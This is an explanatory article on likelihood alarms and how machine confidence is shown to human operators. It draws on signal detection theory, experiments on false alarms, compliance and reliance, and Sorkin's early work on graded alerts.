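# Likelihood alarms and the display of machine confidence to human operators

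## Why two-state alarms lose their users, and what a likelihood alarm changes

A likelihood alarm has several levels of alert, each representing a different probability that something is wrong. Most alarms are two-state alarms ("binary alarm systems" in the research literature), which either sound or stay silent, like a smoke detector or a cockpit icing alert. People who hear many false alarms respond late or stop responding, and Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed and first tested likelihood alarms in the 1980s as a remedy. Designers face much the same problem when an AI system reports its confidence in an output and a person has to decide how to act on it.

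### What a detector can and cannot separate

The standard account of alarms comes from signal detection theory. The condition that the system should detect, such as a fault, a threat or a tumour, is called the event. The detector uses its sensor readings to compute a score, such as the density of smoke in the air, that tends to be higher when the event is present. Scores vary from case to case, and occasionally a harmless case scores higher than a dangerous one. When the scores of harmless and dangerous cases are plotted separately, they form two overlapping humps.

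A two-state alarm sets a threshold on this scale and sounds when the score exceeds it. An event above the threshold is a hit, and one below it is a miss. A harmless case above the threshold is a false alarm, and one below it is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of events that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do.

How well the detector separates events from non-events, wherever the threshold sits, is its sensitivity:

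$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. If both humps are normal and equally wide, d′ is the distance between their peaks. A detector with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40% has z-values of 0.84 and −0.25, so its d′ is 1.09. One with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5% has a d′ of 3.29, which is very good. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both rates together but does not change d′, so reducing misses increases false alarms unless the detector itself improves.

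Designers mostly accept the false alarms and set the threshold low, since a missed fire does far more harm than a needless evacuation. In some systems, the need to warn early is another reason to set it low. Jones and Hansman (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describe the trade-off for collision warnings in cars, where an earlier alert gives the driver a better chance of avoiding the hazard but is also more likely to be unnecessary. Some experimental evidence supports a low threshold. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that a cockpit traffic alert with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a concurrent task, and they judged systems prone to misses to be the harmful ones.

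### Why most alerts are false even when the detector is good

How often an alarm is false depends on how rare the event is as well as on the threshold, and most events worth an alarm are rare. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give the example of an airport security officer whose aid has a hit rate of 95% and a correct rejection rate of 95%. If 1% of bags contain a threat, the probability of a threat when the aid sounds is about 16%.

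Take 10,000 bags, of which 100 hold a threat. The aid flags 95 of those. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless bags, which comes to 495. That makes 590 alerts, of which 95 are true, or about 16%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the bags:

$$P(\text{threat} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.16$$

The officer needs the probability of a threat given an alert. Many people first guess 95%, which is the probability of an alert given a threat.

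A stricter threshold only partly solves the problem. Assuming normal distributions of equal width, suppose the designer raises the threshold until the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%. False alarms drop from 495 to 99, but the hit rate also drops, to about 83%, so the system misses 17 threats instead of five. More than half of the alerts are still false. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that when danger is rare, even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds produce mostly false warnings.

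The share of alerts that are true is the positive predictive value. Its counterpart, the negative predictive value, is the share of silences that are correct. For the security officer it is 9,405 out of 9,410, or 99.95%. Both depend on the base rate, meaning how often the event occurs among all the cases that the system examines, so the same device can behave like two different products in two different places. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, held a simulated detector fixed at the 80% hit rate and 40% false alarm rate used above, and changed only the base rate:

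| Base rate | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | .10 | .98 |
| 18% | .30 | .93 |
| 33% | .50 | .86 |
| 54% | .70 | .72 |
| 81% | .90 | .41 |

Operators rarely know a detector's hit rate, but they can learn on the job how often an alert turns out to be real and how often silence turns out to be safe. These frequencies are the predictive values. Operators' behaviour should follow them, and it largely does.

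### Answering an alarm that is often wrong

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that trust in a warning system consists of compliance (acting when the system alerts) and reliance (not acting while it is silent). The cry-wolf effect, the fall in response after many false alerts, is mainly a loss of compliance. People can also comply too much. The students in Meyer's experiment, who classified items in a simulated production task, partly adjusted to the quality of the warnings but kept responding to worthless ones until the end.

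Getty and colleagues measured how quickly people responded to warnings while doing a tracking task. Participants earned bonuses for quick responses and were penalized for letting the tracking slip. Responses were quick when the warnings' predictive value (the share that were true) was high, and mostly slow when it was low. At values in between, responses were either fast or slow, with few in the middle. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of the data, most responses were still quick when only 39% of the warnings were true, but most were slow at 25%. *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation*, a technical report from MIT, describes the same slowing in pilots under simulated threat. As the false alarm rate rose, they reacted later to missile warnings and were hit by more missiles.

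A single false alert can make drivers slower to give way to the next real emergency vehicle. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) put 80 drivers in a simulator, where an in-car alert asked them to make way for an ambulance or police car coming from behind. Each driver got three alerts, one of them false. Drivers whose first alert was false held up the next real emergency vehicle by 8.45 seconds on average, compared with 1.58 seconds for drivers whose first alert was true. By the third alert, when every driver had received one true and one false alert, the gap had nearly closed (3.95 against 3.6 seconds). In this study, one true alert was enough to undo most of the effect of a false first alert.

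Is it a mistake to ignore such alarms? That depends on what the errors cost. Suppose the operator has no way to check an alert and must simply act or not. If a needless response costs F and a missed event costs M, acting is the better choice whenever the probability p that the alert is true satisfies

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off for p is .5. If a missed threat is more than about five times as bad as a needless search, the security officer should act on every alert, even though only 16% of them are real. Either way, every alert from a two-state alarm has the same p, so the best policy is to answer either all of them or none.

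Many people answer some alarms and ignore others. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding main task and alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched probabilities, answering a share of the alarms roughly equal to the share that were true. About 10% answered all of the alarms or none.

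Matching is a poor strategy when true and false alerts look alike. If 30% of alerts are true, ignoring them all is the right decision 70% of the time, while answering a random 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, a study of choices with money at stake, found that people went on matching even where there was no pattern to find. This counts against explaining matching entirely as a search for patterns, though varying one's responses can reveal real patterns in ordinary life. Many of the matchers rated the better strategy as superior once somebody described it to them, and matchers scored lower than the others on a test of whether people stop to question an intuitive answer. These results suggest that matching is a first impulse that people could override but often don't.

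Manzey and colleagues tested the five versions of the detector in the table above with five groups. In their first experiment, 56 students played the operator of a chemical plant. They did arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system judged each passing container and showed a red or green light. They could intervene or let the container pass, but they could not check whether the light was right. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so the cut-off was .5.

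When the predictive value was .5 or lower, average response rates matched it almost perfectly, but the averages combined different individual strategies. Of the 35 people in those three groups, 16 ignored at least nine alerts in ten, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically all of them, although half or more of the alerts were false. Behaviour changed sharply between .5 and .7. One of the 12 people at .5 answered nearly all alerts, compared with 16 of the 21 people at .7 and .9 combined. At .9, almost everyone did. Even people with a mixed strategy mostly answered more often than matching predicts, for instance 66% of the time when half the alerts were true.

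Over the whole experiment, 35 of the 56 participants followed an all-or-nothing policy, compared with about a tenth of the students in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues. Manzey's participants may have found it easier to commit to a policy because they knew the odds well. They had practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer for every wrong decision, and then seen a table of the system's true hit and error counts. Manzey and colleagues suspect that the remaining participants were reluctant simply to ignore an alarm and settled on a compromise.

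Operators may ignore an alarm without distrusting it. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, analysed data from what appear to be the same 56 people. Participants' estimates of how often the alerts were true correlated with how often they responded (r = .65). Their ratings of trust correlated more weakly with responding (r = .35) and did not explain the link between the estimates and the behaviour. Trust was lowest at a predictive value of .5, where it was hardest to predict whether an alert was true, and somewhat higher at .1. The people who ignored the alarm at .1 seem to have calculated that doing so was worthwhile, and they did benefit, since groups with low predictive values completed more supply orders.

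This makes the cry-wolf effect look more reasonable than its name suggests, though not safer. Participants in the laboratory lost two points for a miss, but in a power plant a miss may kill people, and an operator there who sensibly ignores a usually wrong alarm will sooner or later ignore a correct one. Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators in such places to respond to every alert, as airlines usually require of pilots for the cockpit collision-avoidance system. That works where alerts are rare enough for people to answer them all.

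### Whether false alarms also spoil the silence

If compliance and reliance were fully separate, false alarms would do limited harm. An ideal operator would base the response to alerts only on the positive predictive value and the response to silence only on the negative predictive value.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students who tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had no aid and one had a perfect aid. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The misses did not reduce compliance. When the miss-prone aid sounded, people responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with the perfect aid (0.41). The false alarms reduced both compliance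 and reliance. Responses to true alerts slowed to 1.69 seconds, and tracking suffered even while the aid was silent, apparently because people kept glancing at the gauge even though this aid never missed a failure. This group even detected failures less well than the group with no aid.

This result could have been a special case, because each group had only eight people and the aids made only one kind of error. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, used systems that made both kinds. Sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3, with a red or green cue before each picture. The experimenters varied one predictive value between .75 and .95 while holding the other at .90. They measured compliance and reliance by how far a cue shifted a person's own threshold for reporting a 3, compared with blocks that had no cues. Compliance was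 the same whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time, but reliance depended on the red cues. When only 75% of red cues were right, people gave no weight to green ones, although 90% of the green cues were correct.

Every trial in this experiment had a visible cue and ended with feedback, so false alarms and misses were equally noticeable, and a difference in noticeability is a poor explanation for the asymmetry. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more, so any sign of a faulty system makes them unwilling to do nothing. The journal version, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014), reports the same asymmetry in response times but no significant effect on people's own estimates. It describes compliance and reliance as "separate, but related, forms of trust".

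Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover in any of their four experiments, which involved 256 people in all. Their evidence is weaker on this point, as they acknowledge. They changed the base rate, which moves the two predictive values in opposite directions, and in the first experiment people could show distrust of a green light only by reworking a container that was very probably fine. The two experiments designed to separate the effects agree with each other, and it seems likely that frequent false alarms make people respond less readily to a two-state system's alerts and also stop using its silence to get on with other work.

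### One detector, more than one threshold

Part of this trouble arises because a two-state alarm makes the same sound for a score just over the threshold as for one far beyond it, though the higher score is much more likely to mean a real event. A likelihood alarm keeps the same detector and adds one or more thresholds. With two thresholds in total, a score below the lower one produces silence, a score between them produces a warning, and a score above the upper one produces an alarm.

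In the airport example, the lower threshold stays where it was, with 590 alerts in 10,000 bags, and the upper one is set so that only 0.1% of harmless bags exceed it. On the same assumption of equal normal humps, about 58% of threats exceed the upper threshold.

| | Threats | Harmless bags | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state alarm: all alerts | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Likelihood alarm: alarms | 58 | 10 | 85% |
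| Likelihood alarm: warnings | 37 | 485 | 7% |

The detector has not improved. It still misses five threats and produces 590 alerts, but the officer now has 68 alarms that nearly always deserve action. Someone who tends to respond to every alert or to none can now make that choice separately for each level, which a two-state alarm does not allow.

The drawback is in the bottom row, where the warnings are true less often than the old alerts were but still cover 37 threats. An officer who learns to ignore them will miss more than a third of the threats. Whether the gain is worth this risk depends on where the thresholds lie and whether the officer can look inside the bag. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, describe two bad habits that two-state alarms encourage. Operators ignore alerts, which harms safety, or they check every one against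 the underlying data, which harms productivity. With graded alerts, they could act at once on the alarms and check only the warnings.

Graded alerts are already common, but most show something other than likelihood. A collision warning in a car may flash amber and then sound a buzzer as the gap to the vehicle ahead closes. Its levels show urgency, or how much time is left, and the same hazard passes through them in turn if the driver does nothing. A likelihood alarm typically assigns one level to a single case, such as a bag or a valve, based on the strength of the evidence. Likelihood and urgency can vary independently. A valve may be almost certainly blocked but not matter until tomorrow, while a doubtful radar return may leave twenty seconds to turn.

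Likelihood and urgency are easy to confuse in practice, partly because displays of both tend to use the same colours. In the experiment by Bliss and colleagues, green, yellow and red alarms stood for urgency, and the share of true alarms varied separately. Likelihood and urgency also tend to rise together when a hazard develops over time, because an early alert has to predict further ahead and is more often unnecessary. A driver who sees amber turn to red may conclude that the hazard has become more likely or that there is less time to react, and both may be true.

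## The early work of Sorkin and colleagues

Robert Sorkin (1938–2018) studied hearing before he turned to alarms. According to Acoustics Today's *Obituary* (2019), the psychologist trained at the University of Michigan under W. P. Tanner, an early advocate of signal detection theory, and taught at Purdue University and later in Florida. Much of his early research treated listening as detection over several channels, in which a listener has to combine evidence from more than one noisy source. An alarm and its operator fit the same description, because both monitor the same process through imperfect evidence and the final decision is what matters.

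### Tuning the monitor for the pair

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed systems in cockpits, power plants and automated factories in which a machine monitors first and alerts a person, who then examines the data, confirms or rejects the alert, and acts. They showed that the best alert threshold for the machine alone is not the best for the machine and person together. Designers at the time still usually chose the threshold that gave the machine alone its best balance of hits and false alarms, although Irwin Pollack and Madans had studied such pairings experimentally in 1964.

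The airport example shows why. Suppose the security officer inspects only the bags that the aid flags, recognizes 90% of the threats among them, and wrongly condemns 2% of the harmless ones, with mistakes that are independent of the aid's. The table covers 10,000 bags, including 100 with threats, and counts each missed threat and each condemned harmless bag as one error. The last column assumes that the officer has time for only 150 inspections and lets the other flagged bags through.

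| Aid's threshold | Alerts | Errors, aid alone | Errors, pair, all alerts checked | Errors, pair, at most 150 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 72 | 52 | 46 | 46 |
| Middle | 149 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Low (as in the earlier example) | 590 | 500 | 24 | 81 |

The strict threshold is the best possible one for the aid alone, and the low one produces almost ten times as many errors. But the low threshold works better when an unhurried officer checks the alarms. At the strict threshold, the aid misses 40 threats, and the officer cannot catch them because the aid never flags them. At the low threshold, the aid raises 495 false alarms, but the officer can weed out nearly all of them.

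That advantage disappears when the officer is busy. With 150 inspections available, the officer reaches only about a quarter of the 590 flagged bags and misses most of the threats. The middle threshold works best here, though not in either of the other two columns. Nobody can choose the best threshold from the aid's hit and false alarm rates alone, because it also depends on how much time the officer has.

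Sorkin and Woods found that the performance of the whole system was "highly sensitive" to how the machine's threshold interacts with the human's monitoring strategy, and they expected large gains from setting the threshold with the operator's workload in mind. They also warned that some human-machine pairs can reach only a narrow range of hit and error rates, however the person behaves. In the example, once the aid has a strict threshold, the officer cannot catch more than 60 threats, however careful he or she is.

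The table is optimistic in assuming that the noise affecting the two detectors is independent. Sorkin and Woods assumed that it is partly correlated, which is more realistic. If the officer and the aid work from the same X-ray image, both may mistake an oddly shaped hairdryer for a weapon, so the second look removes fewer false alarms.

Wickens and Colcombe concluded from this analysis that a human with a monitor does better than a human alone only if the monitor's false alarm rate is fairly low. In their own cockpit experiment, a low-threshold aid helped pilots even though it gave four false alarms for every miss. But more than half of the aircraft in the simulator really were on a conflicting course, and the aid was right in 42 of its 58 alerts, so the pilots had far fewer false alarms than the security officer. Both findings can hold, and a designer needs to know the base rate and the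 workload to tell which one applies.

### One threshold after an alert, another after silence

So far the officer has applied the same standard to every bag, but a sensible officer would be readier to see a weapon in a bag that the aid has flagged. Robinson and Sorkin (1985) turned this idea into a theory in *A Contingent Criterion Model of Computer Assisted Detection*. As Bartlett and McCarley (2017) describe it in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, the machine gives its judgement first, and the operator then uses a low threshold after an alert and a high one after silence.

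How far apart should the two be? The operator's own evidence, here the look of the X-ray image, has a likelihood ratio: how probable that image is if the bag holds a threat, divided by how probable it is if the bag is harmless. Let p be the probability of an event given only the machine's output. If the two sources are independent given the true state of the bag, Bayes' rule multiplies them:

$$\text{odds of an event} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

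When both kinds of error are equally bad, the operator should report an event if these odds exceed 1. The ideal criterion for the likelihood ratio is therefore

$$\beta = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

After an alert from the airport aid, p is .16 and β is .84/.16, or about 5.3. The officer should call a threat only if a dangerous bag is at least that many times as likely as a harmless one to produce the image. Without any aid, p is the base rate of 1% and β is 99. After silence, only five bags in 9,410 hold a threat, and β is about 1,900. An alert deserves considerable weight even though it is usually false, because it cuts the evidence the officer needs by a factor of almost 20 compared with having no aid.

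If one error is worse than the other, β is multiplied by the harm of a needless response divided by the harm of a miss. If a missed threat is ten times as bad as a needless search, β after an alert drops to about 0.5, so the officer should search the bag even if the image looks somewhat more like a harmless bag than a dangerous one.

Two formulas give the performance of the pair. A hit can come about after an alert or after silence, and so can a false alarm:

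$$H_{\text{team}} = H_{\text{aid}} \times H_{\text{op|alert}} + (1 - H_{\text{aid}}) \times H_{\text{op|silence}}$$

$$FA_{\text{team}} = FA_{\text{aid}} \times FA_{\text{op|alert}} + (1 - FA_{\text{aid}}) \times FA_{\text{op|silence}}$$

H is a hit rate and FA a false alarm rate, and "op|alert" means the operator's rate on cases where the aid has alerted.

If the officer from the first table, whose d′ is about 3.3, looks at every bag and uses the ideal criterion, the officer recognizes 88% of the threats among flagged bags and wrongly condemns 1.5% of the harmless ones. For unflagged bags, the figures are 28% and 0.004%. The team's hit rate is .95 × .88 + .05 × .28, or about 85%, and its false alarm rate is .05 × .015 + .95 × .00004, or about 0.08%. The team therefore makes about 23 errors, consisting of 15 missed threats and eight condemned harmless bags, compared with about 50 for the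 officer alone and 52 for the aid alone at its best threshold. The joint sensitivity, meaning the d′ computed from the team's final decisions, is about 4.2, well above the 3.3 of the officer or the aid alone.

These results assume an ideal officer. Real operators shift their thresholds in the direction the model prescribes, but Bartlett and McCarley report that the shifts in earlier experiments were too small. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes the supposed strategy as "sluggish".

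Robinson and Sorkin's model has two thresholds because a two-state alarm has two outputs. The reasoning also holds for more outputs, so the same formula gives a criterion for every level of a likelihood alarm. The criteria for the levels in the earlier airport table are as follows.

| Aid's output | Share that are threats | Ideal criterion β |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 85% | 0.17 |
| Warning | 7% | 13 |
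| Silence | 0.05% | about 1,900 |

After an alarm the burden of proof reverses, and the officer should clear a bag only if the image points clearly to a harmless one. After a warning the officer should want better evidence than after an undifferentiated alert. If the officer applies these criteria perfectly, the team's errors fall from 23 to about 17, although neither the detector nor the officer has become any more sensitive. The gain comes from information that the two-state alarm had and threw away. (A machine that passed on its exact score would throw away even less, and later models of ideal teamwork start from that case.)

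The gain is larger when the officer's own evidence is weaker. For an officer who is distracted or badly trained, with a d′ of 1, the same calculation gives 96 errors with the two-state alarm and 51 with the likelihood alarm. The two-state alarm's alert is false so often that this officer's weak evidence can't confirm it, so most threats get through. The likelihood alarm's "alarm" level is reliable enough to act on almost without looking. On this account, likelihood information should help most when operators have little attention for the raw data.

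### Reading several numbers at a glance

To test such ideas, Sorkin's group needed a monitoring task in which they knew exactly how much evidence was on the screen, so they took one from detection theory. Mabry's (1987) Purdue master's thesis, *A Detection Theory Analysis of Visual Display Performance*, which Sorkin supervised, describes the version that Sorkin and Weldon used in an unpublished experiment. On each trial, a computer drew one to 16 values from either a "noise" distribution with a mean of 0 or a "signal" distribution with a mean of 0.85. Both distributions were normal with a standard deviation of 1. People saw the values briefly, as two-digit numbers or as gauges, and said which distribution they came from. The task simplifies the problem of a control-room operator, for whom each instrument provides weak evidence about the state of the plant.

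A single value separates the two conditions with a d′ of 0.85, which allows about 66% correct answers when signal and noise are equally common. The best strategy with several values is to add them up. For n values, the means of the two sums lie 0.85n apart, and the standard deviation of each sum is √n, so

$$d'_{\text{ideal}} = \frac{0.85\,n}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.85\sqrt{n}$$

Four values give an ideal d′ of 1.7, or about 80% correct, and 16 values give 3.4, or about 96%.

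Mabry compared numbers with gauges, in a row or in a square, for exposures between roughly a tenth and half a second. Adding elements helped people only up to a limit, which depended on the format and the exposure time. People did best with gauges in a horizontal row. With numbers, only a few elements near the centre influenced their answers. Sorkin (1988) summarized the group's results on such displays in *Auditory Pattern Memory*, a report to the US Air Force, which paid for some of this research. People give most weight to the part of a display they are looking at and to the most informative elements. When the elements are sounds heard one after another, people favour the first and the last.

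Adding four numbers is trivial for a computer but surprisingly hard for a person who has half a second, especially one who is also steering. The task therefore favours an automatic monitor, and probably a likelihood alarm as well.

### The first likelihood alarms

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) introduced the idea under its present name in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. Participants' main task was tracking, a standard laboratory substitute for flying or steering. Their second task was to monitor a display of four numbers and decide whether they came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated intelligent monitor also evaluated the numbers and indicated how likely a signal was.

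It did so on four levels, which according to Bartlett and McCarley ran from no signal to an urgent alarm. The top label shows how early displays of likelihood began to use the language of urgency. The experimenters tried two forms, a visual alert whose colour showed the level and a synthetic voice that spoke it. The voice let operators keep their eyes on the tracking task, but it might also have been one more thing to attend to.

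Sorkin and colleagues drew three conclusions. First, automatic monitoring can improve performance on both the main task and the monitoring task. Second, likelihood alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks, and people can use the information from the alarms in their own decisions. Third, likelihood alarms do not necessarily add to the load on attention.

The first of these is about having any automatic monitor. Someone who no longer has to keep reading four numbers can attend to steering, and a two-state alarm provides that relief too. The case for likelihood levels depends on how a graded monitor compares with a two-state one, and the results of that comparison were more modest. Almost two decades later, Wickens and Colcombe summarized the experiment and wrote that likelihood information had no effect on tracking. It improved performance on the monitoring task when the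 tracking was difficult.

This pattern fits the contingent criterion model. When tracking is easy, people can look at the numbers themselves, so a finer-grained alert adds little. When tracking is hard, they see less and depend more on the monitor, like the distracted officer above. It is less clear why tracking did not improve. If people could skip the doubtful alerts or deal with them quickly, they should have had more attention left for tracking. They may instead have used that attention to make better decisions about the numbers.

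The experiment supports little interpretation beyond this. Later accounts give the number of participants as four. Sorkin had come from psychoacoustics, where a few practised listeners who each complete a great many trials can be enough to test a model, but four people are too few to show much about how operators in general will behave. The small sample matters most for the findings of no difference, because the experiment could easily have missed an improvement in tracking. It could also have missed an added load on attention, which weakens the third conclusion as well. Later comparisons had more participants, but their results were mixed. Bartlett and McCarley list several in which graded alerts helped and others in which they did not, and Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, found that graded alerts did not reduce the drawbacks of a low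 threshold.

In their 1988 article, Sorkin and his co-authors raised the concern that likelihood displays might make pilots less responsive and so reduce safety, according to Bustamante and Bliss (2005) in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*. In the airport example, officers might learn to ignore the warnings. Bustamante and Bliss tested 30 students, who answered fewer alerts overall with a likelihood alarm but more of the true ones.

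That result is reassuring only on average. A likelihood alarm can raise operators' response to true alerts overall while lowering it for the true alerts that look doubtful. This can happen because most true alerts fall in the top level. Whether this tradeoff is acceptable depends on what the doubtful cases are. If they are early stages of the same faults, a later alarm may still catch them, but if they are a different kind of fault that the detector recognizes poorly, operators may learn to overlook that kind altogether.

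### Why people turn alarms off

In the same year Sorkin published a short note in an acoustics journal, titled *Why Are People Turning Off Our Alarms?* Operators of locomotives, aircraft and industrial plants were disabling their warning systems in places where a missed event could kill people. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues summarize his reasons as alarms that sounded too often, unpleasant signals and many false alarms. He recommended that designers consider the human and the alarm as one system, which restates the argument of the 1985 analysis as practical advice for alarm manufacturers. According to the obituary, the thresholds chosen for automatic alarms produced too many false alerts, and this is the explanation that leads most directly to likelihood alarms.

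Stanton and colleagues cite an estimate that a major incident at a nuclear power station produces 50 to 300 alarms a minute, and a study of process operators in which only 7% of alarms led to any action. Their review found little evidence that suppressing unimportant alarms helps operators. In one comparison, operators using an advanced display that suppressed 80% of the alarms and colour-coded the rest needed more control actions and more time to bring the plant under control. Stanton and colleagues suspect that suppression removes information that operators use, even if they seldom act on it.

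Their own experiment suggests that the pace of alarms may matter more than the share of them worth noticing. Forty-five people sorted scrolling messages into target alarms and others while comparing rotated figures in their spare moments. Changing the share of targets between 2%, 6% and 10% made no measurable difference, but people detected targets less well when a message arrived every second than when one arrived every four or eight seconds. With five people in each of nine groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the share. Participants also had to classify every message, so they could not give up on the alarms as real operators do. Still, the effect of pace fits Sorkin and Woods's point that the right threshold depends on how many alerts a person has time to examine.

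A likelihood alarm marks doubtful alerts as doubtful instead of suppressing them. An officer who is tempted to disconnect the whole aid could then silence only those alerts and keep the rest. Sorkin also complained about unpleasant sounds, which need a separate remedy because an alarm that is nearly always right can still be so loud that it is hard to think.

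## Choosing what the machine's confidence refers to

The contingent criterion model needs one number from the machine, the probability of an event given its current output. Many displays label some other number "confidence". At a baggage checkpoint, a figure of 90% may mean that this bag has a 90% chance of holding a threat, that the machine classifies nine bags in ten correctly, that it detects nine threats in ten, or that it is fit to run the checkpoint today. The designer has to choose one of these meanings before computing anything, because their values can differ widely for the same machine.

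### Several percentages for one detector

The airport aid from the earlier example shows how far apart they can be.

| What "confidence" could refer to | Value for the airport aid |
|---|---|
| Probability of a threat in this particular bag | Different for every bag |
| Positive predictive value (share of alerts that are true) | 16% |
| Negative predictive value (share of silences that are correct) | 99.95% |
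| Overall accuracy (share of all bags judged correctly) | 95% |
| Hit rate and correct rejection rate | 95% each |
| Fitness for the whole task | Depends on the day's bags, staff and equipment |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide when events are rare. An aid that never sounded would classify 99% of bags correctly, more than the real aid does. The predictive values come closest to what the officer needs, but each is an average over many bags. A likelihood alarm's levels divide those bags into smaller groups, and a probability for each bag would be more specific still.

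Even a probability for the single case can be ambiguous. Machine confidence, in the strict sense, is the system's estimate of the probability that its current output is correct. After an alert, this is the probability of a threat, but after silence it is one minus that probability, so "98%" beside a silent indicator means a 2% chance of a threat. With a low threshold, the display may show the word "threat" next to a confidence of 16%. This looks like a malfunction, but the aid is working as intended because its designer decided that a 16% chance justified an alert. Labelling the number "chance of a threat" in every state avoids both problems.

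### Which figure helps operators

Du and colleagues compared three of these quantities in an experiment with 60 university students, who controlled a simulated swarm of drones. In each ten-second trial, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair and reported whether any of four photographs from the drones showed a person. They could see only one task at a time, and each switch took half a second. A detector called out "Danger" when it detected a person. Participants could act on its output at once or check the photographs first. They earned up to ten points per trial for tracking and up to five for detection, with more for reporting a threat quickly.

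All participants did 50 trials with a poor detector (d′ of 1.5) and 50 with a good one (d′ of 3). Threats appeared in 30% of trials. Each group learned a different true description of the same detectors, and the figures stayed on the screen throughout. In the table, compliance is the share of alerts after which participants reported a threat without looking at the photographs. Reliance is the share of trials without an alert in which they neither looked at the photographs nor reported a threat.

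| | Overall accuracy | Predictive values | Hit and correct rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures shown, poor detector | 74% | 54% and 92% | 87% and 69% |
| Figures shown, good detector | 90% | 78% and 97% | 93% and 89% |
| Trust from 0 to 100, poor / good | 53 / 77 | 53 / 72 | 59 / 70 |
| Compliance, poor / good | 32% / 58% | 18% / 48% | 33% / 55% |
| Reliance, poor / good | 47% / 80% | 84% / 91% | 38% / 60% |
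| Total score out of 15, poor / good | 10.58 / 12.15 | 10.97 / 12.22 | 9.93 / 11.38 |

The type of information made no significant difference to trust or compliance, but it strongly affected reliance. People who knew the predictive values usually did not check the photographs when the alarm was silent, while those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates kept checking. The checking hurt their tracking and had little benefit, since all three groups detected threats about equally well. The hit-rate group had a significantly worse total score than the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

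Hit rates mislead because the user still has to combine them with the base rate, which the experimenters did not disclose. A participant who reads that the detector correctly stays silent in 69% of harmless trials may conclude that silence is right 69% of the time, when the true figure was 92%. That mistake would explain why this group distrusted silence, though the experiment did not test this directly. Du and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) gave operators the hit rate in words ("slightly under 100%") and found no clear benefit.

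Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of following the detector, so that people should rely on 92% of silences if 92% are correct. This is probability matching, and the scoring rules favor a different policy. After a silence from the poor detector, looking at the photographs could gain at most about 0.4 points on average (an 8% chance of a threat worth up to five points), and looking took time from tracking. The best policy was probably to rely on every silence. After an alert, nearly half of the reports made without looking would be false, and each false report forfeited five points, so looking could gain about two points before subtracting the loss in tracking. Du and colleagues think that participants checked alerts too often, partly because they found tracking boring. By these estimates, much of that checking was sensible, at least with the poor detector.

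Every group received figures, so the experiment cannot show whether disclosing them is better than letting people learn from experience. Participants had feedback after every trial and could have worked out the predictive values themselves. Du and colleagues gave the figures only as percentages. People usually reason better with counts, such as "13 of 24 alerts were true", and counts might have helped the hit-rate group.

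Predictive values change with the base rate, so hit and correct rejection rates are the right figures for comparing detectors before buying one. For the operator's screen, the designer should convert these rates into predictive values using the local base rate, and recalculate them when the base rate changes.

The three groups reported similar trust but behaved very differently, which bears on how designers should judge their choice. In *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of how autonomous systems can inform their users' trust, Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) argue that designers should try to calibrate what people do with a system, not how much they say they trust it. They cite work in which feedback about a system's performance raised reported trust without a matching change in behaviour.

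### Two reasons for the same 60%

Even if the designer chooses to display the probability of the event in the present case, a single percentage doesn't show the source of the uncertainty. Some uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as fog, a weak signal or a blurred image (aleatoric uncertainty), and some arises because the model was trained on too few similar cases (epistemic uncertainty).

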